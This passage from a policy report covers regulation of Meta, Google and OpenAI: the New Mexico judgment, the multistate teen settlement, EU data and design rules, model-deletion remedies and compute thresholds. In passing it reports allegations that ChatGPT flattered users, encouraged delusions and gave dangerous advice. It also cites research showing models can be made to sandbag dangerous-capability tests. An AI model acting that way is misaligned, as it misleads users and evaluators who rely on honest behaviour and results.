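| Notifications | None for minors from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, with exceptions for urgent alerts and messages from connections | |
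| Likes | Counts hidden from minors unless a parent agrees to show them | |
| Ranking | Notices explaining the risks and how to reset recommendations | Changes to the design of Meta's algorithms |
| Contact with adults | No messages from unconnected adults, and no recommending minors' accounts to them | A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook |
| Age | Proof of age from users Meta predicts are under 13, and an attempt to build a better prediction model within two years | Compulsory identification for young teenagers, or a judge's ruling on their age |
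| Oversight | Public reports to the court twice a year | A child safety monitor |

Judge Biedscheid agreed with the state that infinite scroll, autoplay and algorithmic recommendations help produce addictive or problematic use, but refused to order Meta to change them. His reasons were partly free-speech law and Section 230, and partly that Meta's competitors use the same features and were not parties to the case.

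Biedscheid refused to regulate Meta's algorithms, including which posts they show users, with one practical exception. Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who isn't already connected to it, and an algorithm makes those recommendations.

Much of the order came from Meta's own proposals. The main effect of those parts is to keep the protections in place after the publicity fades, because Meta can't weaken them for five years without the state's written agreement or the judge's permission.

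The state wanted a monitor that would decide what to measure and what level of harm was acceptable. Biedscheid thought the request was vague and compared it to letting an air-quality inspector choose the pollutants, set the limits and perhaps tell the factory to make something else. The judgment instead contains requirements that the court can check, such as the hours of the notification curfew. Another requires Meta to improve its rate of detecting new child sexual abuse material by at least 5 percent by the end of the five years.

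The 90-hour monthly cap comes closest to the way Meta makes money, since it limits the time Meta can sell to advertisers. It averages three hours a day, so it won't affect a teenager who uses the apps for two. The order could matter a great deal to the heaviest users while hardly affecting Meta's revenue. The top 1 percent of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spent at least 290 minutes a day on Facebook, or about 145 hours in a 30-day month. The cap would remove 55 of those hours, and at $0.002 a minute, Meta would lose $6.60 a month from each such teenager.

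### The multistate settlement

Most states were pursuing Meta together. Several began a joint investigation of Instagram in 2021, and 33 sued in federal court in October 2023. They accused Meta of deceiving the public and of violating COPPA, the federal law that restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13. Claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial in Oakland. Meta settled in the trial's second week, on August 26, 2026, twenty days after the New Mexico judgment.

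The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (JURIST, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that a federal judge approved the multistate deal the same day. The deal is a consent judgment, so a court can enforce its terms against Meta.

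The daily limit for teenagers starts at two hours, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. For the heaviest users, this is much stricter than New Mexico's cap. A teenager who now spends 290 minutes a day would lose 170 of them, or 59 percent, compared with 38 percent under the New Mexico order. A daily limit also prevents teenagers from using most of a month's allowance in one week of the school holidays.

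*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) describes the other main changes. Meta must restrict teenagers' access and notifications at night, hide like counts by default and interrupt long sessions with prompts to take a break. It must also remove certain filters that imitate cosmetic procedures and give parents more controls. It must not personalize the optional chronological feed for teenagers.

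Within a year, Meta must also sort its users into children under 13, teenagers and adults, and its methods must reach set levels of accuracy. Biedscheid had concluded that COPPA prevented the New Mexico court from ordering Meta to request personal data from children, even to check their ages. The remedy in the multistate agreement depends on age checks, because Meta can't apply a time limit for teenagers until it knows which users are teenagers.

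The states also won something close to the monitor that Biedscheid refused. Meta and a committee of no more than six attorney general offices will choose an independent auditor, who can examine the company's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group that works on the design of social platforms, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents may therefore never see the evidence of whether the changes worked.

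None of the terms that Bansal and Hendrix list restricts advertising or the data Meta collects to sell ads. In 2023 Meta had already limited advertisers to targeting teenagers by age and location, but it still used records of teenagers' activity to rank their feeds, which the settlement allows by default. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, made a similar criticism in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) and called for more action on the "abusive underlying data practices."

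### Payments that depend on rivals

The published totals differ mostly because some include Texas. New Jersey's attorney general put the multistate agreement at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to PPC Land. Meta (2026) told investors that states would receive about $12.7 billion over a decade and another $5.3 billion if two conditions were met, for a total of up to about $18 billion.

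According to Meta, the conditions require its competitors YouTube and TikTok to introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night mode and age checks. Each must also pay an amount that matches Meta's conditional payment. Half of Meta's remaining payment depends on YouTube's payment and the other half on TikTok's.

Bansal and Hendrix list Snap as a third rival that must accept equivalent restrictions. They describe three ways a rival could do so: a settlement or similar commitment, a state or federal law that imposes the same duties, or verified voluntary compliance. The two accounts agree on YouTube and TikTok but leave unclear whether Snap could delay the stricter limits. Under Meta's payment formula, the release of the money does not depend on Snap.

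If the rivals join, Meta will extend its night-time block and shorten its daily limit. The states therefore accepted weaker protections for now, and stronger ones depend on companies that hadn't signed the agreement. If Meta accepts stricter terms with any one state, the others receive the same terms within 30 days.

### How large is $17.1 billion?

Spread evenly over ten years, the maximum multistate payment is $1.71 billion a year. That is about 0.85 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, or roughly three days' worth. If the rivals never join, the yearly payment falls to $1.21 billion, or 0.6 percent. DLN News reported that Meta's shares closed about 1 percent higher on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't see the settlement as a threat to the business.

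The settlement would look larger to a manager deciding how to treat American teenagers than the usual comparison with total revenue suggests. Raffoul and colleagues estimated in *Social media platforms generate billions of dollars in annual ad revenue from U.S. youth* (2023) that Instagram earned about $4 billion in 2022 from American users aged 13 to 17. The maximum yearly payment would be about 43 percent of that amount. Meta also expected to record the cost faster than it pays the cash, with a legal expense of about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than 15 percent of that quarter's revenue.

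The New Mexico verdict helps explain why Meta might pay so much to avoid further trials. New Mexico has about 2.1 million of the country's 340 million people. If every state had won penalties at the same rate per resident, Meta would have owed about $60 billion before paying for any treatment. That figure is a measure of the risk rather than a prediction, because state laws have different maximum penalties and some juries would surely have sided with Meta.

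States that settled gave up the chance of a larger award. New Mexico's penalty and fund come to about $440 per resident. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) expects up to $313 million, or about $53 per resident, and the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced $117 million, or about $23 per resident. In exchange, the states that settled avoided the expense of a trial and the risk of losing the award on appeal.

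The payments themselves do little to change Meta's incentives, because the company owes the same amount whether teenagers use Instagram for ten minutes or two hours. Meta still benefits from each extra minute, and only the prospect of another lawsuit makes harmful design more expensive.

### Praise and criticism

Among the state offices that negotiated the settlement, the Alabama Attorney General's Office called it a "monumental victory," and the Wisconsin Department of Justice said it was the largest state consumer-protection settlement with a single company outside the tobacco agreements of the 1990s. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, promised that the product changes would arrive within months.

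Some outside groups were also pleased. James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that the deal proved "the prospect of paying real money works." Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance thought that quieter notifications, hidden like counts and the option to turn off algorithmic feeds would reduce compulsive use and social comparison.

Arturo Béjar, who once led child safety work at Meta and testified against it in New Mexico and Oakland, was more cautious, warning parents not to treat the agreement as an "all clear" and saying it left major problems unsolved. He wants companies to have a duty to achieve results, with someone independent measuring how often young people are harmed. Most of the settlement instead requires Meta to install particular features. If teenagers get around the time limit or find the remaining two hours just as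 distressing, Meta could comply and still fail to protect them.

Jennifer King of Stanford objected that the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy organization Tech Justice Law, thought it relied too heavily on parents and didn't change the default algorithms that keep children on the apps. Their objections concern changes like those refused in New Mexico. Judges and negotiators have been more willing to limit when and how long teenagers use the apps than to change how Meta chooses what they see.

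Calvert (2026) reasonably points out in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that a settlement is a compromise, and that groups with a mission are rarely satisfied by one. PPC Land notes that the settlement also doesn't end the suits by injured individuals and school districts, or claims from certain state investigations that Colorado's attorney general had identified in a letter the day before. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement won't stop the flood of addiction lawsuits, if Meta hoped it would.

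### Texas and personal data

Texas had earlier sued Meta and Google over the collection of data itself. A 2009 Texas law bars companies from capturing a person's face geometry or voiceprint for a commercial purpose without telling the person and getting consent. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta in February 2022 over a Facebook feature that had scanned faces in photographs and suggested the names of people to tag.

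In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years, separate from its later child-safety settlement with Texas. The amount equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, a very small number for a feature that Facebook had offered to millions of Texans for years. As in New Mexico, the total could have been almost anything, depending on how violations were counted.

Meta announced in November 2021, three months before Paxton sued, that it would shut down Facebook's face-recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people, so the lawsuit did not cause the shutdown. By then, Meta had already faced a costly class action under a similar law in Illinois. But the state laws seem to have influenced Meta's later decisions. When it began testing facial recognition in October 2024 to catch scam ads that used celebrities' faces, it left out Texas and Illinois.

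Google's $1.375 billion settlement with Texas in May 2025 resolved Paxton's claims that the company had tracked people's locations after they thought they had turned tracking off, misled users about the privacy of Incognito browsing, and collected face and voice data without proper consent. Google admitted no wrongdoing. It said that the claims were old, that it had long since changed the policies in question, and that the settlement required no new changes to its products.

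Unlike the child-safety cases, the Google case dealt with data that supports the company's revenue model, because location records can help target ads. But the settlement mostly addressed past conduct. It cost Google's parent company, Alphabet, about 0.4 percent of its 2024 revenue, and Google could continue to sell targeted advertising.

The legal claims also depended on deception or missing consent. A company can often satisfy such laws with a clearer notice and a button marked "I agree." People who share Balkin's doubts about whether users understand what they are agreeing to would see this as a serious weakness. To reduce how much data companies collect, a state would need a law that limits collection even when users consent.

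### The suits against OpenAI

States have begun using similar methods against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight other states sued on October 14. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

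OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. Meta has also called for rules that would bind its competitors. An industry-wide rule can protect more people than a settlement with one company, but a company that asks for such a rule still hasn't answered an accusation about what it has already told its customers.

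The states' central accusation against OpenAI resembles the one that New Mexico's jury accepted against Meta. The states have to prove that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety, not that ChatGPT is worse than other chatbots. Consumer-protection laws generally allow a court to impose penalties and order a company to stop the deception. If a court counted misled teenagers and imposed a $5,000 penalty for each, as in New Mexico, a case involving 100,000 teenagers would cost OpenAI $500 million. Each $5,000 penalty would be more than a customer on a $20 monthly subscription pays in 20 years.

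OpenAI will have trouble arguing that harmful conversations result from unusual misuse. Judge Biedscheid considered that argument when ruling on the chatbots in Meta's apps. Meta had shown at length how teenagers evade its safety tools, and then expressed what Biedscheid called "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use the chatbots as instructed. The judge thought mischievous and malicious use was to be expected. The order requires Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized conversations with its chatbots. The order doesn't bind courts in other states, but their judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

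The suits against OpenAI have less to do with the company's revenue model than the cases against Meta do. The alleged harms come from what the chatbot told people, and a subscription-funded chatbot could give the same bad medical advice as one with ads. A ban on targeted ads would not prevent such advice, and it would not have prevented the chatbot's flattery after the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

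A court could make OpenAI change its safety claims, add warnings or strengthen its protections for children. It could also order the company to stop ChatGPT from encouraging delusions or helping people plan violence. Such an order would result from a consumer-protection claim but would regulate how an AI model behaves. To comply, OpenAI might have to retrain the model or add new filters.

Such changes would probably reduce OpenAI's sales less than an equivalent restriction would reduce Meta's. Long chats with flat-fee subscribers add costs but no revenue, so ending an unhealthy conversation early could save OpenAI money, as long as the customer doesn't cancel. That could change if OpenAI comes to depend on advertising.

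## Data and design rules written in advance, and what they changed

Lawmakers can write specific duties for data and design in advance instead of relying on lawsuits over past conduct. The European Union has done this more than any American state. Its rules have changed what Meta must ask its users, but so far they have done little visible damage to Meta's revenue.

### Consent, minimization and bans

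Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires a company to have a legal ground for every use of personal data. Consent is one of six grounds. To be valid, it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give.

The GDPR also requires data minimization, so a company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose. The weakness is that the company chooses the purpose. A map app needs little more than a location to give directions, but a company trying to predict which ads people will click can find a use for almost any data. The EU's highest court has limited this freedom. According to *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, the court ruled that companies like Meta can't personalize ads without some limit on how much data they use, what type,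 and for how long.

Two newer laws add to the GDPR. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) covers "gatekeepers," very large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A gatekeeper needs consent before it combines a person's data from different services, and it must offer a less personalized but equivalent service to people who refuse. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans platforms from targeting ads with profiles based on sensitive traits such as religion, or with any profile of a user they are reasonably certain is a minor. It also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates.

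The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about 20 states have their own. Most of these laws let people opt out of targeted ads but put few limits on what data companies collect. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, is among the strictest. A company may collect only the data reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the customer requested. It may not sell sensitive data, such as health information, even with consent. It also may not sell the data of people it should know are under 18, or use that data to target ads at them.

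Maryland's law is less clear about adults. The state could argue that data collected for ads fails the necessity test, because Instagram users don't request advertising. But the law also gives adults a right to opt out of targeted ads, which would be pointless if companies already couldn't show them.

In 2024, California and New York passed laws on platform design that require a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed," roughly one that ranks posts using data about the user. New York's law takes effect only after the state's attorney general completes detailed rules.

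| Kind of rule | Example | What the company must do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | GDPR, DMA | Ask before using or combining data | Write the question and design the screen |
| Minimization | Maryland | Collect only what the requested service needs | Dispute what the service needs |
| Ban on a use | DSA ban on profiling minors for ads | Stop, even if the user would agree | Match ads to the content of the page |
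| Design rule | California and New York feed laws | Get a parent's consent for a minor's personalized feed | Keep that feed for adults |

### Pay, or accept tracking

Meta operated under the GDPR for more than five years before asking Europeans for consent to personalized ads. It first argued that the ads were part of its contract with users. Ireland's data protection regulator rejected that argument and fined Meta €390 million in January 2023. Meta then relied on its "legitimate interests," another of the GDPR's six legal grounds, until the EU's highest court ruled against it that July. In November 2023 Meta asked for consent, but people who refused had to pay for an ad-free subscription, which cost €9.99 a month on the web.

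The European Commission decided that this choice broke the DMA because it left out the free, less personalized version that the law requires. It fined Meta €200 million in April 2025, as SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reported. According to Truth on the Market's *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, the fine covered only the period from March 2024, when the DMA's duties began, to November 2024, when Meta changed its offer.

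The €200 million fine was small compared with the maximum under the DMA, which is 10 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, or 20 percent for repeat offenders. Euronews (2026) put Meta's 2024 revenue at about €150 billion, or roughly €200 million every 12 hours. The Commission could therefore have fined Meta up to about €15 billion, 75 times as much.

If a company continues to break the DMA, the Commission can impose a recurring penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue. For Meta, the maximum would have been about €20 million a day, enough to exceed the original fine in ten days. BEUC credits the threat of this penalty with the changes Meta made in June 2025 and January 2026.

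Meta had already added a free option with less personalized ads in November 2024, but its screens made the option easy to miss. Users first chose between paying and seeing ads. If they chose ads, a screen told them they were "all set" before they reached the choice about their data. BEUC thinks most people probably stopped there. The January 2026 version removed that screen. The European Commission welcomed the plan in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) and promised to collect evidence on how many people took the new option.

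BEUC still considers the new version unlawful. The first screen again asks people to choose between ads and a subscription, and personalized ads are probably preselected on the later screen. People who choose less personalized ads must also watch ad breaks. BEUC's objection to the breaks is persuasive, because Meta doesn't need to interrupt people just because it has less personal data, though the breaks can help it recover some of the money it loses when each ad is worth less. Check My Ads' *Open Letter DMA vs Meta* (2026) asks for three equally prominent options on the first screen, with nothing preselected and no ad breaks.

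Meta has challenged the fine before the EU's General Court. It argues that the Commission misread an earlier judgment and ignored the views of data protection authorities, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that Meta also says the decision forces an "unviable business model" on it. Meta (2026) wrote in its March compliance report that the Commission had "compelled" it to change how it presents the less personalized option. Meta is using the new screens while it contests the decision. BEUC has asked the Commission to start imposing daily penalties.

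In October 2025, Meta (2025) warned investors that further changes to its less personalized ads could significantly reduce its European revenue as early as that quarter. Three months later, Meta (2026) said it had "aligned with" the Commission on the changes. The outlook Meta published in July 2026 didn't mention them, and its worldwide revenue was still growing quickly. Less personalized ads may sell better than Meta feared, or few people may have chosen them.

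Meta's loss depends heavily on how many users choose less personalized ads. Suppose each user who does brings in half as much money as other users. Meta would lose 0.5 percent of its European advertising revenue if 1 percent of its European users chose that option, and 20 percent if 40 percent did. NOYB, a privacy group, claims that more than 99 percent of people consent when the alternative is to pay, according to Taylor Wessing. Either loss is possible under the same legal right, and the design of the screen where users choose could determine which one occurs.

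### The finding on addictive design

The Commission is also using the DSA against the features that keep people scrolling. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 10, 2026), it said Meta had failed to properly assess or reduce the risks of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also said that Meta had disregarded information about how long minors use the apps at night, and that people could easily dismiss its time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers.

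The Commission wants Meta to turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default, introduce effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations less focused on engagement. Judge Biedscheid refused to order such changes in New Mexico. The Commission is also concerned about vulnerable adults, whereas the American settlement deals with teenagers.

But the finding is preliminary. Meta can examine the evidence and reply, and the Commission must consult a board of national regulators before it makes a final decision. A fine could reach 6 percent of Meta's worldwide annual revenue, or about $12 billion based on its 2025 revenue. The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026).

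The Commission's case against Meta may be difficult to win. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the basis for the finding against Meta "contestable." The DSA requires very large platforms to assess serious risks and take reasonable steps against them, but it doesn't specifically ban infinite scroll or autoplay. The Commission therefore has to show that Meta's precautions were inadequate and that the changes it wants are a reasonable response. A law that banned autoplay for minors would be easier to enforce, although companies could replace autoplay with something the law didn't mention.

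The case could also end in a negotiated agreement. On November 30, 2026, the Commission closed a separate DSA dispute with Meta, about reporting illegal posts and appealing moderation decisions, by making Meta's promises legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), issued three days later, concerns scam advertisements. That case is more closely tied to how Meta makes money, because scammers pay for their ads. One suggested remedy is for Meta to verify its advertisers' identities.

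### What the GDPR did to tracking

Researchers can measure the GDPR's impact because it took effect on a single day and covered European users but not most others. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology companies more than 27,000 popular websites used, including companies that place ads and measure audiences. A week after the law took effect, the websites' use of these companies for EU visitors had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small companies than large ones. By the end of 2018, use had returned to its earlier level.

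*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) uses records from a company that worked with many online travel sites to compare sites in countries covered by the GDPR with similar sites elsewhere. The number of consumers the company could observe fell by about 12.5 percent, but it could track the remaining ones for about 8 percent longer. The researchers suggest that many of the people who opted out had already been deleting their cookies, the small files that let a site recognize a returning browser, and so had appeared in the data as a new person after each deletion. Once they left the data, advertisers valued the remaining consumers more highly, which made up for part of the lost revenue.

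*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) found that recorded page views and online sales from EU users both fell by about 12 percent across 1,084 companies that used Adobe's analytics software. The figure combines lost business with lost measurement, because a shopper who refuses tracking can still make the same purchase without appearing in the records.

These studies suggest that the GDPR reduced tracking modestly at first and that some of the reduction was temporary. They concern ordinary websites more than social networks, which collect plenty of data through their own apps.

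### Apple's permission prompt

Apple imposed a stricter rule in April 2021, when an iPhone software update required apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, advertisers had relied on an identifying number that Apple assigned to each phone. If someone saw a shoe ad on Instagram and later bought the shoes in the retailer's app, the retailer could send Meta this identifier and the details of the sale. Meta could then tell that the ad had worked and look for similar customers. After the update, apps no longer received the identifier if the phone's owner refused permission. About a year later, the analytics company Flurry estimated that only around a quarter of users agreed to tracking when an app asked.

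In February 2022, Meta's finance chief told investors that the change would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Meta's own results show what followed:

| Year | Revenue | Change in revenue | Change in ads shown | Change in average price per ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $117.9 billion | +37% | +10% | +24% |
| 2022 | $116.6 billion | −1% | +18% | −16% |
| 2023 | $134.9 billion | +16% | +28% | −9% |
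| 2024 | $164.5 billion | +22% | +11% | +10% |
| 2025 | $201.0 billion | +22% | +12% | +9% |

In 2022 Meta's annual revenue fell for the first time. If Meta's estimate was right, revenue would have been about $126.6 billion without Apple's rule, so the rule cost it about 8 percent. Revenue also suffered because the dollar was strong, advertisers were cutting their budgets, and users were spending more of their time on TikTok. Meta was also moving people toward short videos, which earned less per minute than its older formats.

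Meta recovered quickly. Its revenue rose by more than $18 billion in 2023, when it showed many more ads at lower prices, and by 2024 prices were rising too. Meta had invested heavily in AI that could predict which ads would work from the data it still had, including everything people did inside its own apps, which Apple's rule didn't restrict. It also benefited from Chinese retailers seeking customers abroad. Advertisers in China supplied about 10 percent of its revenue in 2023, up from 6 percent the year before. Meta expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion for the last quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). That would bring the year's total to at least $254 billion, more than twice the 2022 figure.

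Meta might have grown even faster with the data, so this growth doesn't prove that losing the data was harmless. Experiments isolate the effect better. Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and Moakler (2025), some of whom had worked at Meta, studied more than 70,000 advertisers in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*. For a small share of each advertiser's audience, Meta chose whom to show ads to without data from outside its apps. The researchers estimated that losing this data would raise the typical advertiser's cost of winning one additional customer by 37 percent, from about $44 to $60. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

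*Evaluating the Impact of Privacy Regulation on E-Commerce Firms* (Aridor and colleagues, 2024) found similar damage after Apple's change. Ads that depended on outside data became much less effective, and revenue at online retailers that had relied heavily on Meta fell by more than a third relative to retailers that had relied on it less. Meta recovered, but many of the small businesses buying its ads may not have.

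Some tracking also continued. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. Far fewer could use Apple's identifying number, but the apps contained about as many tracking tools as before. Nine used details of the phone to create a substitute identifier, which Apple's rules forbid.

### Banners or bans

Critics of consent rules point to the pop-up banners on European websites. People click through them to reach the page, and companies design them to get the answer they want. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 British websites that used the most common banner software and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements of the law as the researchers interpreted it. In a small experiment with 40 people, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by more than 20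 percentage points. The Commission has accepted part of this criticism. In November 2025 it proposed letting people refuse with one click or set their preference once in their browser.

Bans on specific uses avoid the problem because there is no consent question to manipulate. Under Maryland's law, a company can't get around the ban on selling health data by offering a discount to customers who agree. A regulator also needs to show only that the company sold the data, not that a screen with three buttons influenced someone's decision.

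But bans also have costs and gaps. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million over claims that YouTube had collected children's data without their parents' consent. From January 2020, YouTube stopped showing personalized ads on videos made for children and turned off features such as comments. *COPPAcalypse?* (Johnson et al., 2023) followed about 5,000 popular American channels. It found that channels for children produced 13 percent less content than they otherwise would have and that their views fell by 20 percent. Whether that was bad for children depends on what they did instead of watching, which the study couldn't measure.

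A ban that protects minors, like the time limits in Meta's settlement, depends on knowing users' ages. The DSA's ban on profiling minors applies when a platform is reasonably certain of a user's age, but doesn't require it to collect more data to find out. A ban on targeting by religion has a different gap, because advertisers may be able to reach much the same people through their interest in certain foods, holidays or charities.

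Apple's rule also relied on a pop-up, which complicates the criticism of consent. Apple wrote the main question, gave both answers equal prominence and forbade apps to withhold features from people who refused. When someone refused, the phone withheld the identifying number. Meta wrote the question for its own European users, and those who refused faced a subscription fee or ad breaks. A consent law could copy Apple's conditions, although few regulators have anything like Apple's control over the device.

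### Deleting models trained on unlawful data

Data rules can also apply directly to AI models. If a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deleting only the data leaves the company with most of the benefit. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has therefore required some companies to delete the models too, a remedy that lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

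In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete any algorithms derived from that data. It was the agency's first such order. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum paid no fine but had to delete the face-recognition models it had built with pictures from customers of its photo-storage app. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to pay $1.5 million and delete any algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement for a face-recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

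These were small or specialized systems. Deletion would be far more expensive for the developer of a large model, because training adjusts the same billions of numbers in response to all the data. An engineer can't find and remove the numbers that came from one person's photos. Suppose a model cost $300 million to train and 1 percent of its data was unlawful. The developer might have to spend the $300 million again and would lose sales in the meantime. That risk gives developers a strong reason to check data before training, but a judge might hesitate to impose a loss so far out of proportion to the violation.

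The FTC can still seek this remedy, and its existing orders generally last 20 years. But the clearest examples date from 2019 to January 2025, when the FTC finished cases requiring sellers of location data to delete products built from that data. The agency has since become more lenient toward AI companies. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, saying the order burdened innovation. The Rytr order had not involved deleting a model, but developers now have less reason to expect the FTC to demand deletion.

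The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, said in December 2024 that they too could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. But European law doesn't always require consent for training. In May 2025 Meta began training AI on the public posts of adult Europeans, relying on its legitimate interests and letting people opt out. A German court refused to stop it. Meta therefore needs Europeans' consent to use their data for personalized ads, but can train a model on their public posts unless they object.

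A deletion order depends on how a developer obtained its data, so it offers no protection against a dangerous model trained entirely on lawful data.

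## Regulating AI models by their capability

Some dangers of AI depend on what a model can do, regardless of how its developer earns money. A model that can find a way into a hospital's computers is as useful to a criminal who pays $20 a month as to one who uses a free version with ads. Regulators therefore want to find such abilities before the public gets the model.

Waiting for harm before acting, as the states did with Meta, is riskier with such models. Meta can switch off a notification that keeps teenagers awake, but a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Developers also don't always know in advance what a larger model will be able to do. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about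 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers think such jumps come from tests that give no credit for near misses, but near misses are often useless in practice too, so a regulator could still be surprised.

Regulators can't examine every model closely, so they need a quick way to pick out the ones that might be dangerous. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using training compute. Larger training runs generally produce more capable models, and compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. A cloud provider can also check how many chips a customer used without seeing the model or its data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and most startups. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the chip time for a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million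 at 10^26.

Compute is also hard to fake. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could make its model do badly on a test without making it less capable. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij and colleagues (2024) got leading models to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. If a developer cuts its training compute instead, it will usually get a weaker model.

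### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training text. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

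A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore uses

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That amount of training compute is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below California's threshold of 10^26. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text uses 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both. These examples are close to two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024. The larger model would need training on about 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

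For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct estimate is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. Counting all the parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above it.

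A regulator can check an estimate against the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 16,000 of these chips 12 weeks at full speed, or 30 weeks at a more realistic 40 percent. A cloud provider would have records of an order that large. But Meta and Google own their data centers, so a regulator would have to rely on the companies' records or inspect the data centers.

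Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count toward a compute threshold. The EU includes fine-tuning (the later rounds of training) and the production of artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and largest round, because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent more compute and other companies may repeat it many times. This advice is now outdated. When xAI introduced Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, as on pre-training. A model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and as much reinforcement learning would total 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cross California's threshold only because California counts both.

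### What the EU, California and New York require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Main duties | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report incidents | Publish a safety framework, report incidents |
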